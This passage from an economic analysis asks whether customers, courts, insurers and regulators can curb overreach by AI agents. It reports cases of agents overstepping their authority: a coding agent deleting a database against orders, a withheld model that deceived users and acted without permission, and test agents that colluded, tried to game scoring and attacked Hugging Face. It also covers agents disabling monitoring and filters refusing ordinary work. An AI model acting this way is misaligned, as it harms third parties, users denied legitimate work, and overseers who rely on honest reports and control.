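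The posts don't show how many users did each. Ma and colleagues based their description of users widening access on a close reading of 40 short excerpts, and one person can write many posts. The posts also date from January to April, when OpenClaw's users were mostly enthusiasts.

Some people may have paid $599 or more to isolate their agents by running them on a separate Mac mini. Apple said it expected shortages of the Mac mini and Mac Studio to last several months because of demand for AI (Chowdhry, 2026, *Apple Reports Mac Mini And Mac Studio In Short Supply*). According to *Good Luck Getting a Mac Mini for the Next ‘Several Months’*, OpenClaw's users wanted the Mac mini partly as a dedicated computer for agents. But a spare computer is also convenient for an agent that runs day and night, so we can't tell from the purchases how much buyers would pay for isolation alone. An agent on a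 separate machine can also still empty an inbox if its user has logged it in.

The developer Gavriel Cohen built NanoClaw, a smaller, more restrained rival to OpenClaw, to avoid OpenClaw's security risks. Koetsier reports in *NanoClaw is a new OpenClaw, but safer* that it gained thousands of GitHub stars in a few weeks. So there was some demand for a safer version, though OpenClaw had a head start and far more attention.

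Employers were stricter than individuals. Meta and other large technology companies banned OpenClaw over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behavior, according to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026). If an employee's agent leaks customer data, the company suffers the consequences, while the employee gets most of the convenience. The security company Sophos doubted that even experienced organizations could make OpenClaw safe "while still retaining any productivity value". If that is right, restraining the agent would remove much of its capability, because the same features make it useful and risky.

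The posts Ma and colleagues studied suggest Sophos was too pessimistic, at least for individuals. In 76.4% of the posts about access that mainly described how well the agent did its job, users got what they cared about, and several credited this to limits they had set in advance. But those limits were much looser than a security team would demand.

OpenClaw's growth shows that at least some people will accept a known risk of overreach for a powerful agent, but not that most would. Its three million users amounted to about one for every 300 people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. The posts Ma and colleagues studied come only from people who used OpenClaw or tried to, so they leave out people who read the warnings and never tried it. The installation, which one user who finished it called "still annoying as hell to setup", may have put off others for reasons unrelated to risk.

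### Leaving because an agent refuses

Users can also punish a provider whose product does too little. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that sent some requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. People on X soon reported that developers were moving to OpenAI's Codex because the filters flagged ordinary work.

Those posts are weak evidence. They come from a small group of programmers who follow new models closely and chose to announce that they were switching. A post doesn't show whether its writer cancelled a subscription, used both products or came back the next week. There is no public count of how many users left.

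There are better figures for how often the filters intervened. In early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no switch to the older model. The same article says the filters appeared "quite sensitive", judging by examples users had posted. Both can be true if the interventions happened mostly in a few kinds of work.

In independent tests, Fable 5's refusals lowered its scores much more on some subjects than on others. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored the model twice, first letting Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, then counting the refusals as failures. Fable 5's overall score barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which dropped it from second place to 94th. A biologist could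 reasonably have stopped using Fable 5 because of the refusals, though most programmers would hardly have noticed them.

Some of the anger was about another Anthropic safeguard, for requests related to developing advanced AI models, that gave users no sign when it took effect. After complaints, the company made the safeguard visible and called its earlier choice "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 11 June. It had hidden the safeguard partly because a hidden one could be narrower and so catch fewer innocent requests. A spokesperson told Fortune that users might now see more false positives while Anthropic refined the filters. The demand for openness therefore conflicted with the demand for fewer refusals, at least for a while.

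Developers had other reasons to switch that summer. Willison (2026) noted that in July Anthropic let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, whereas OpenAI seemed confident that it wouldn't have to restrict GPT-5.6 in the same way. Anyone using subscription totals to measure the effect of refusals would have to separate it from the effect of these limits.

This kind of refusal is not restraint as defined here, because the user has authorized the work and the provider has ruled it out. Someone who leaves over one is objecting to lost capability, and might be just as unhappy with an agent that deleted their files.

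Users can punish lost capability much more easily than overreach. A developer sees a refusal at once, knows which company is responsible, and can try the same request in a rival product. But a user whose agent has read a private file without permission may never find out. So even if users disliked refusals and overreach equally, providers would hear more about refusals and lose more customers over them. To keep those customers, a provider would have a reason to make its agent somewhat bolder than they would choose if they could see everything it did.

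### What is restraint worth to users?

To measure how much usefulness people would give up for restraint, researchers need to vary the two separately, which choice experiments can do. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used one to measure how much people cared about different ethical principles in AI systems. Zou's experiment also included price, and estimated the value of avoiding human review at $11.20 a month. Neither varied an agent's autonomy, error rate and price together.

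A suitable experiment would offer pairs of invented agents that differ in their monthly price, how many tasks they complete, how many questions they ask and how many times they overstep. A model of the choices would estimate the weight of each feature:

appeal = a × tasks completed − b × questions − c × oversteps − d × price

As in Zou's study, dividing c by d gives a dollar value, here for avoiding one overstep a month. Dividing c by b gives the number of questions users would answer to avoid it. With invented weights of 0.6 for c, 0.02 for b and 0.05 for d, users would pay $12 or answer 30 questions to avoid one overstep. A designer needs the ratio of c to b to decide how often an agent should ask.

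People who choose between imaginary agents don't have to pay for them or answer their questions, so the researchers would also need a field trial. Each participant would use three versions of the same agent on their own email and calendar, for a month each and in random order. The first would act on its best guess about what the user wants. The second would ask before doing anything the instructions didn't clearly cover. The third would skip those actions and list them at the end of the day. Compared with the first version, the second mostly adds interruptions and the third mostly loses capability, so the trial would measure the two effects separately.

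At the end, participants would bid real money to keep each version for another three months. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty (2026)* uses a suitable method, in which people bid from a fixed sum for the chance to use an AI tool on a task. The researchers draw a price at random, and anyone who bid at least that much buys at the drawn price. People do best by bidding what the tool is worth to them, because the bid decides only whether they buy, not what they pay. Someone who values a version at $8 but bids $5 would miss the chance to buy it at $6, and if they bid $12 they might have to pay $10. *PRISM-X* (2026) adapted the idea to weekly subscriptions for AI assistants, using the cost of providing the service as the price.

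Half the participants would receive a weekly list of everything the agent had done without authorization. If only this group bid more for the restrained versions, that would mean people mind overreach but don't notice it without the list. If this group still bid most for the first version, that would mean people prefer the more useful agent even when they know it overreaches. Participants who quit partway through would count as bidding zero.

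Serious overreach would happen too rarely for such a trial to study it just by waiting for incidents. With a 2% monthly chance of a serious incident, only about 20 of 1,000 participants using the boldest version would have one in a month. Staging reversible incidents would help, but people who consent to that are probably more relaxed about overreach than most.

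## When does customer pressure change what companies build?

Even if many users would like a more restrained agent, a provider needs a reason to build one. Economists worked out decades ago when customers can supply that reason. Their models concern ordinary products, but recent product changes at Replit, Microsoft and OpenAI allow a rough test of whether they also hold for AI products.

### Reputation

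In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) ask when a seller will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. They assume that managers care only about money and that buyers can't check for high quality before they pay. In their model, once a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next period, and nobody pays it for high quality again.

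Even then, competition can push the price too low for honesty to pay. If the price only just covers the cost of good quality, an honest firm makes no profit on future sales and so loses nothing when its customers leave. It does better to sell poor quality at the full price once. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality, which they can check for themselves. A firm therefore keeps its promise only if the price is far enough above cost that:

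honest profit per period ÷ r > profit from one period of cheating ÷ (1 + r)

The interest rate per period is r. The left side is today's value of an honest profit that continues forever, and the right side is today's value of one period's profit from cheating. Klein and Leffler quote Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because of the precious metals in their care.

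In an earlier example, restraining an agent cost the provider $20 a year per user. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and the provider would keep its users forever if it continued to restrain the agent. If it stops, and every user finds out and leaves within a year, a profit of just over $1 a year per user is enough to make continued restraint the more profitable choice. If only half find out and leave, and the rest stay for good, that profit has to be more than $22. If only one in ten finds out and leaves, it has to be more than $190, which is most of the $240 a year that a $20-a-month subscription brings in before costs.

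So reputation can protect users much better against an agent that deletes files than against one that quietly reads them. Klein and Leffler say cheating is more profitable when customers talk to each other less, forget being cheated, or are continually replaced by new customers who haven't heard about it. They add that a large firm has less to gain from cheating, because a buyer's friends and family are more likely to be its customers too and can pass on what they learn. By that logic, ChatGPT's users should hear about overreach sooner than users of a little-known agent.

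### The customers closest to leaving

A provider also has to decide how much restraint to offer. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) analyses a monopolist that chooses quality as well as price. A small change in the product can alter the choice of a marginal customer, who is close to leaving or joining. Spence argued that the market fails because prices don't reflect how much quality is worth to the other customers, who would buy anyway.

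Suppose a provider has 1,000 users. Its agent is worth $30 a month to 500 committed users and $20 to 500 marginal ones, and each user costs $5 a month to serve. The provider does best by charging $20 and keeping everyone, for a monthly profit of $15,000. Its engineers have time for one improvement, and both options cost the same to build:

| | More restraint | New feature |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly value to each committed user | $6 | $2 |
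| Monthly value to each marginal user | $1 | $4 |
| Total monthly value to users | $3,500 | $3,000 |
| Highest price that keeps everyone | $21 | $24 |
| Provider's monthly profit | $16,000 | $19,000 |

Restraint is worth $500 a month more than the feature to users as a whole, but the provider makes $3,000 a month more by building the feature. The provider can raise its price only by what the improvement is worth to marginal users, who would leave if it charged more. Committed users therefore pay $4 more for a feature worth $2 to them.

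A provider could build too much restraint into its product if the people close to leaving or joining were the ones who cared about it. The result therefore depends on what those people want, and the evidence is mixed. Some programmers said they left Claude Fable 5 because it refused ordinary work, and heavy users of AI apps, who probably have the most accounts connected and the most to lose from overreach, hardly ever quit. But some people don't use AI for personal advice because they worry about their data, and a more restrained product might win them as customers.

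Spence points out that a regulator would need to know how much all customers value quality on average, which is hard to find out. A provider that tests a new safeguard by watching cancellations has a similar problem, because it learns only what the safeguard is worth to people who might cancel. Switching costs give each AI provider some committed users, even though none is a monopolist.

### Why a rival may keep quiet

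A restrained provider may not advertise what its bolder rival hides. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. In their example, a Hilton room costs $100 to supply. Hilton advertises it for $80 and makes up the difference with $20 of extras, such as parking and phone calls, that guests don't think about when they book. A competitor called Transparent charges $100 for a room, charges nothing for extras and warns travellers about Hilton's fees.

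A traveller who hears the warning could move to Transparent for $100, or book the $80 room at Hilton and avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi. If that causes $10 worth of inconvenience, Hilton costs them $90 and is still the better deal. Transparent's warning has helped Hilton's guests without persuading any of them to switch. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

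Something similar could happen with agents. Suppose a bold agent costs $15 a month because its provider makes another $5 per user from data that the agent collects without authorization. A restrained agent costs $20, and its provider publicizes what the bold one does. A user who hears this can disconnect their sensitive accounts from the bold agent and lose convenience worth $3 a month. The bold agent's effective price is then $18, still below $20, so they have no reason to switch. The bold agent's provider can keep charging $15 as long as enough other users haven't heard about the data collection or don't react to it.

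This is only an analogy, because the model is about extras that customers can avoid buying. If users can't easily block the overreach, those who hear about it have a reason to leave, and a rival whose agent is more restrained gains by telling them. The result also depends on many customers not thinking about the drawback. If they all did, they would assume the worst of any firm that didn't disclose it, so firms would disclose. Few buyers are that attentive. In a survey that Gabaix and Laibson cite, only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

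AI companies sometimes publicize a rival's drawbacks, as Anthropic did with its Super Bowl advertisements about ads in ChatGPT. Restraint would be harder to advertise because few users can check how often an agent oversteps, whereas anyone can see whether an assistant shows ads. Every agent in the authorization benchmark also overstepped sometimes.

Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* predicts that makers of consumer agents will have to prove their agents' loyalty, because people won't trust an agent that doesn't have their best interests at heart. But it also warns that a company's agent could subtly steer users towards products with higher margins. Users who don't notice this won't ask for proof, so the prediction depends on someone else detecting the steering.

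### Replit after the deleted database

Replit changed its product soon after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. The order of events in 2025 was:

- 15 May: Replit said it was introducing separate databases for development and live use. It was also sandboxing its agent to prevent accidental deletion of key files, according to Plushcap's *May 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of the company's blog.
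- 18 July: Lemkin posted on X that the agent had deleted his database.
- 20 July: Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the company had started rolling out automatic separation of the databases over the weekend, according to SFist (2025).
- 21 July: Replit announced a test version of the separate databases for new apps, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025).
- 29 July: Replit described its new safeguards in a post that referred to Lemkin's case.

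Lemkin complained before the rollout, and Replit acted too quickly for a fall in subscriptions or a regulator to have forced the change. Lemkin kept using Replit throughout. But his complaint was public from the start, so Replit may have been responding as much to potential customers who read it as to him.

Replit probably didn't get the idea from Lemkin's complaint, since it had announced the main safeguard, separate databases, two months earlier. Replit (2025) described its mid-May release as "all about safety and security" but didn't list separate databases among the new features, so they may not have been ready. Lemkin's posts may have led Replit to finish the work sooner or to make the separation automatic. Without them, customers might have waited months longer for it.

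Replit responded mostly by limiting the damage its agent could do, but Lemkin's main complaint was that the agent had ignored his orders, including eleven warnings in capital letters to stop changing code. In its account of the incident, Lemkin's company SaaStr praised the separate databases but said that users still couldn't enforce a freeze on changes. Replit also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code, and Tessl (2026) lists a "Plan Mode" among Replit's later updates. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that the changes were "good, important steps on a journey".

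The new system inconvenienced at least one customer. Developers now had to move database changes into the live app themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. In a thread on Replit's forum, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user accepted the reasons for the separation but found it "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. Someone suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would undo the protection. One thread can't show how common such complaints were, but it is an example of customers pushing in the opposite direction from Lemkin.

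### Recall before its release

Microsoft changed its Recall feature before any customer could leave over it. Recall regularly takes snapshots of a PC's screen so the user can search for things they have seen. Like an agent, it needs broad access to private information to be useful, though it isn't an agent itself. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to ship a preview on new PCs on 18 June.

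Fortune (2024) reported that by 22 May, data protection authorities in the UK and Ireland had asked Microsoft for information. Criticism grew over the following weeks. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Flips Off AI Recall After Alarming Privacy Backlash Concerns*, a researcher showed how to extract the data Recall stored using only "very basic SQLite parsing".

On 7 June 2024, Microsoft announced in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. The PC would decrypt snapshots and let users search them only after users proved they were present. On 13 June, Microsoft postponed the general preview and said members of its volunteer testing programme would get Recall first.

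Microsoft credited customer feedback for the change, and people could have refused to buy the new PCs. But regulators had started asking questions within two days, and a company that receives an inquiry has reason to expect an order later. Researchers and journalists also kept up their criticism until Microsoft acted. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these pressures mattered most.

The new default may matter more than the other changes, because defaults strongly affect what people choose, as the gift card experiment showed. Recall's critics got Microsoft to make the private option the default for everyone, including people who had never heard of the dispute. They did so in 18 days, before users had formed habits around the feature or Microsoft had any revenue from it to protect.

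### Permissions on phones and in coding agents

Phone permissions changed much more slowly. Early iPhone and Android systems left users' data largely unprotected from app developers, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. Apple and Google limited what apps could take only after several years, multiple scandals about apps copying personal data, and action by the Federal Trade Commission. Users had few ways to punish either company, because they couldn't easily see the copying and would have found similar problems after switching to the other system.

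Users of coding agents have put pressure on providers by turning safeguards off. Anthropic could see from its own records that many Claude Code users avoided permission prompts, so they didn't need to leave or complain to exert that pressure. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the prompts as the default with an automated reviewer that mostly doesn't interrupt people.

This may also have made users safer, since the reviewer caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did. But a company that watches how people use its product learns much more about what annoys them than about overreach they never noticed.

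Users can't see some safeguards. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, without a built-in way to control authorization. Later versions added one, but Genasci Smith and colleagues report that it remains optional and that developers have adopted it unevenly. Users are unlikely to know whether an agent's developer included it, so they can't reward the developers who did.

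### What business buyers can do

A company that buys an agent has more options than an individual. It can test the agent on its own work, read the logs, negotiate the contract and block the agent on every employee's computer.

Negotiation could also solve the problem Spence identified. Suppose the 500 committed users in the earlier example all work for one company. If the provider builds the feature, each employee gets $32 of value a month for a price of $24, a gain of $8. If it builds restraint, each gets $36 of value for $21, a gain of $15. The company would therefore pay up to $3,500 a month extra for restraint, and the provider would accept anything over the $3,000 in profit it gives up. Individual users can't easily make such an offer, because each would be better off letting the others pay.

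Providers build controls for business customers. Microsoft's plan for Recall let a company's IT administrators prevent snapshots on managed computers. Replit's May 2025 release let large customers add and remove users through their own identity systems, which controls who can use the agent but not what the agent may do. Companies have long wanted control over who uses their software, but they may not ask as routinely for limits on an agent's actions until there have been a few expensive incidents.

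After its own incident, SaaStr advised other businesses to keep agents out of live systems unless a person had given explicit, temporary permission, and to ensure that every action was logged and reversible. It recommended using the products for prototypes and other non-critical work until they improved. Businesses that follow this advice make a partial exit, in which they keep using agents but withhold critical work. That could cost a provider a lot of money if the most valuable contracts are for critical work.

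Some companies went further and banned OpenClaw. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that Chinese authorities also restricted its use in banks, government agencies and state-owned enterprises. In those organizations, the pressure came from the state rather than from the buyers' judgement of the product.

Bans show that some employers won't tolerate the risk, but purchasing records would be better evidence of whether an agent's conduct affects sales. Researchers could compare contract renewal rates at companies where an agent had overstepped and at similar companies where none had. They could also count how many contracts give the buyer a right to inspect the agent's logs, or to compensation after an unauthorized action. Surveys of executives would be less convincing, because a manager who calls security a top priority may still choose the most capable provider, much as people who worry about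 privacy still share their data.

A business buyer also may not want what its employees want. An employer has good reason to stop an agent from leaking customer records, but may not mind if the agent reads staff messages. Microsoft seems to have anticipated this kind of conflict, because it let employers' administrators turn Recall's snapshots off for employees but not on.

### The model OpenAI did not release

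On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). But in internal tests it was more deceptive than the model before it, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done.

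It had also become worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. This is overreach as defined here, and OpenAI gave it as one reason for withholding a more capable product.

Customers can't have left over a model they never used, but OpenAI may have expected some to leave if it released the model. In Klein and Leffler's theory, the threat of losing customers can keep a firm honest even if no one leaves. A provider worried about its reputation would therefore hold back a model like this one, and there would be no departures to count.

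OpenAI had other reasons for caution, though. Zeff notes that the decision followed a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue across the industry. In August, OpenAI had expanded its safety tests of an earlier Astra model and paused some internal work because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Hacking mostly endangers people other than the paying customer.

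*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. Customers don't see what a model does inside OpenAI, so her mention of internal safety suggests that their reactions weren't the only concern. Nothing OpenAI has said publicly about GPT-6.1 shows that customers caused the decision to shelve it.

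The decision is also hard to explain as a response to marginal customers who care mainly about features, because they would probably have welcomed a model that finished more work by itself. But OpenAI may not have given up much. By mid-November it was offering GPT-6.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra later recorded the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. It would be harder for OpenAI to hold back an overreaching model if the repair took a year and a rival was already selling something better.

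## Which overreach can customers not punish, and who else can?

An agent that oversteps can help its user while harming someone else. It may pass a correspondent's phone number to a company, or send thousands of requests to a small website whose owner pays for the traffic. In Gray Swan's test, an agent freed up space, as its user wanted, by deleting a file that belonged to another team, which had no subscription to cancel.

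### A $50 gain and a $200 loss

Suppose a phone company pays its customers $50 for each new customer they refer. A user asks an agent to cut their phone bill. The agent finds the name, address and date of birth of someone who once bought a bicycle from the user, and signs that person up. The user gets $50, and the stranger loses $200 in time and money cancelling the unwanted contract.

Together they are $150 worse off. But the rule for staying or leaving counts only the user's own losses, so by that rule this agent is worth $50 more than one that would have left the old emails alone. A user who knows exactly what happened and cares only about money would stay, even with better rankings and easier switching.

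Some users would mind on the stranger's behalf, and would leave over this incident if sparing the stranger was worth more than $50 to them. But MIT students gave up their friends' email addresses when offered free pizza, which suggests that many people wouldn't leave.

Economists call the stranger's loss an externality because it falls on someone outside the deal. The stranger could offer the user $100 to call the agent off, and both would gain, but in practice the stranger learns about the agent too late, if at all.

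### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. It gave tens of thousands of agents a set of exercises and intended each to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

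METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the exercises were scored so that they could cheat. Many had impossible tasks. Some agents joined the attack even after noting in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

This was large-scale overreach. The users were OpenAI's researchers, who had authorized attacks on practice software, but the agents attacked another company. The researchers didn't benefit either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents did it all "for no improvement on evaluation score".

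Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

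OpenAI reported no effect on "OpenAI customer data, product functionality, or availability". Both accounts can be true because they concern different companies' customers, and a ChatGPT subscriber would have noticed nothing.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had done it, and it said so publicly on 21 July. A stranger harmed by a less closely watched agent might never find out whose it was.

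Hugging Face's investigation also shows that it is much easier to punish a refusal than an attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it immediately switched to an open model on its own computers. It couldn't punish the attack in the same way, because as a victim it had no product to stop using.

### Did OpenAI's customers react?

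Nobody appears to have published a measure of how OpenAI's customers responded to the break-in. The company had more users worldwide in September than in February, but that could be true even if many cautious business customers left. An analytics company could compare OpenAI's cancellations in the weeks after 21 July with those at rival providers. Comparing only OpenAI's own cancellations before and after that date would be misleading, because Americans were using chatbot apps less that summer anyway.

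There are reasons to expect a small response from customers. ChatGPT still worked, and most of its users had probably never heard of the victim company. Customers who disapproved also had no obvious alternative. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their own agents escaped test environments and attacked companies, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

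OpenAI still locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training runs and tightened its monitoring. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems, so it had reasons to act that had nothing to do with customers. If the agents had harmed only outsiders, OpenAI would have had less reason to fix the problem.

### People who never chose the agent

Suppose an agent saves an employer $30 a month per worker, partly by reading staff messages, and each worker would give up $40 a month to stop the agent from reading their messages. The employer keeps the agent. A worker who objects can only change jobs, which costs far more than $40 a month.

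Workers rarely know what an agent reads, and few people choose a job on that basis. If workers knew which employers used such agents, those employers might have to pay higher wages and would then bear some of the harm. Job applicants are in an even weaker position, because a rejected applicant has no contract with the employer or the agent's provider. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) notes that companies already use AI to screen applicants.

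Workers may do better together than alone, because a works council or union can refuse an agent without any single worker having to resign. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor staff.

### Losses too rare to learn from

Customers learn slowly from rare losses, but their provider may learn much faster. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of costing its user $1 million. A provider with ten million users would see about 100 such losses a year.

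If the loss hits everyone at once, even the provider has no past cases to learn from. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in ten years. Suppose it would cause $50 billion of damage and the provider is worth $10 billion. Preventing it is worth $500 million a year to society (1% of $50 billion). But the provider can lose only what it has, so it has reason to spend no more than $100 million a year (1% of $10 billion).

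### What a lawsuit can charge for

Liability makes a provider pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. In the phone example, suppose blocking each such referral would cost the provider $50 because it makes the agent less valuable to its user. If the provider has to pay for the stranger's $200 loss, it will block the referrals.

But the stranger has to find out what happened, prove it, and decide that $200 is worth the trouble. If only one stranger in five collects, the provider expects to pay $40 per referral and lets the agent continue. Compensation alone is enough to stop this only if more than a quarter of the strangers collect.

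Penalties larger than the harm can make up for missed cases. California is asking for up to $2,500 per violation in its suit against OpenAI. A $2,500 penalty would lead the provider to block the referrals if just over 2% of them resulted in one.

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the California suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. It alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. It also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

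OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face, but not that it broke the law, and no court had ruled on the allegations by early December. Its spokesperson told Boone that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint, but it also implies that customers would gain little by leaving for another lab.

The state got information that customers couldn't. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the break-in one of "80 known incidents". The complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, Xinhua reports. This is the state's account, which OpenAI may dispute in court.

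The size of any penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each person OpenAI had misled, and there were a million, the total would be $5 billion. If the penalty is small, an order to change how OpenAI runs its tests could matter more.

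A drawback of the deception claim is that a company can reduce its liability by promising less about safety. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on promises, but a court would have to accept that a break-in at one company, and the risk of more break-ins, interferes with rights the public shares.

### Investigations before any finding

In October 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer harms. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the subpoenas to growing public concern about the most advanced models. A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence but doesn't mean the agency has found wrongdoing.

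In the US, the FTC may be able to act against some of the harms that customers can't punish. It can treat a practice as unfair if the practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. An agent that reads private files without its users' knowledge might qualify, since they could hardly avoid it. It's less clear that the rule covers injury to a company like Hugging Face.

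An investigation can pressure a company before reaching any conclusion. Axios reported later in October that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

State officials are also demanding that OpenAI account for the break-in. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that Pennsylvania is one of 15 states making the demand. The announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but the main model involved was for internal use only. The error matters because a rule about released products would not have covered most of the agents' activity.

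### Auditors who need an invitation

Customers, insurers and courts all need someone to establish what an agent did. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate on its premises for six days. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They had to review more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long records of agents' work, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

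OpenAI also chose the dates the researchers could cover and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, lists what the investigation did not cover, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and whether the planned repairs were adequate. A business would want to know all three before deciding whether to renew its contract.

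The researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting them again. METR says this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but that it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry wouldn't face that problem. As the technology newsletter Platformer points out, OpenAI didn't have to publish as much as it did. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

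### Insurers

An insurer can charge for risky behaviour before anyone is harmed. Suppose a firm pays $14,000 a year for cover against claims by outsiders, or $10,000 if its agent can't send anything outside the firm without approval. Saving $4,000 a year gives the firm a reason to demand a more restrained agent, even if it has never had an incident. If the insurer charged the same either way, the firm would have less reason to restrain its agent than if it had no insurance, because it would no longer pay for the harm the agent does to others.

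Insurers can't yet price the difference well. Claims Journal reports that they have few past claims to work from, and that traditional cyber policies are written for security events such as a hacker getting in. But an agent can cause a loss using access its owner gave it. In one of the article's examples, a company lets an agent into its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent exploits one and exposes sensitive data. The insurer may dispute the claim because there was no outside attacker.

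In August 2026, most insurers were clarifying how existing policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. QBE said it would still cover a conventional cyber incident that began with AI. A few companies, including Armilla AI and Munich Re, sell cover for specific AI failures. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims by outsiders. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes insurers preparing to exclude AI risk. By December, Lyons was writing about new exclusions and coming court fights.

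If insurance excludes an agent's mistakes, the firm using the agent must pay for them, so it will probably be more careful about which agent it uses. But if the firm is small and the harm is large, it may be unable to pay a victim who wins in court. Insurers worry most that one widely used model will cause losses at many companies at once, which is also when insurance would be most useful. They can't spread that risk across customers if all the customers claim together.

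### Objections to relying on courts and regulators

Courts are slow. By the time California sued, four months after the break-in, OpenAI had already described its new safeguards, in August. A judgment may take years and concern models that nobody uses any more. Liability may have most of its effect earlier, when a company considers what a future court might make it pay, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of its response came from fear of lawsuits.

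Heavy penalties can also block useful actions. Suppose a referral earns the user $50 but costs the stranger $30. A provider that had to compensate the stranger in full could still allow the referral, and nobody would lose. If the provider instead faced a one-in-ten chance of a $2,500 penalty, it would expect to pay $250 and would block the referral. Agents might then ask about everything, which would bring back the permission prompts that users approve without reading. One answer is to reserve large penalties for companies that hide incidents or ignore harm they know about, and to require only compensation in other cases.

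Lawsuits may also discourage companies from being open about their agents' failures. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise, so a company that had published less might have given the state less evidence to use. A legal duty to report serious incidents would reduce this problem, because companies would then face a penalty for staying silent.

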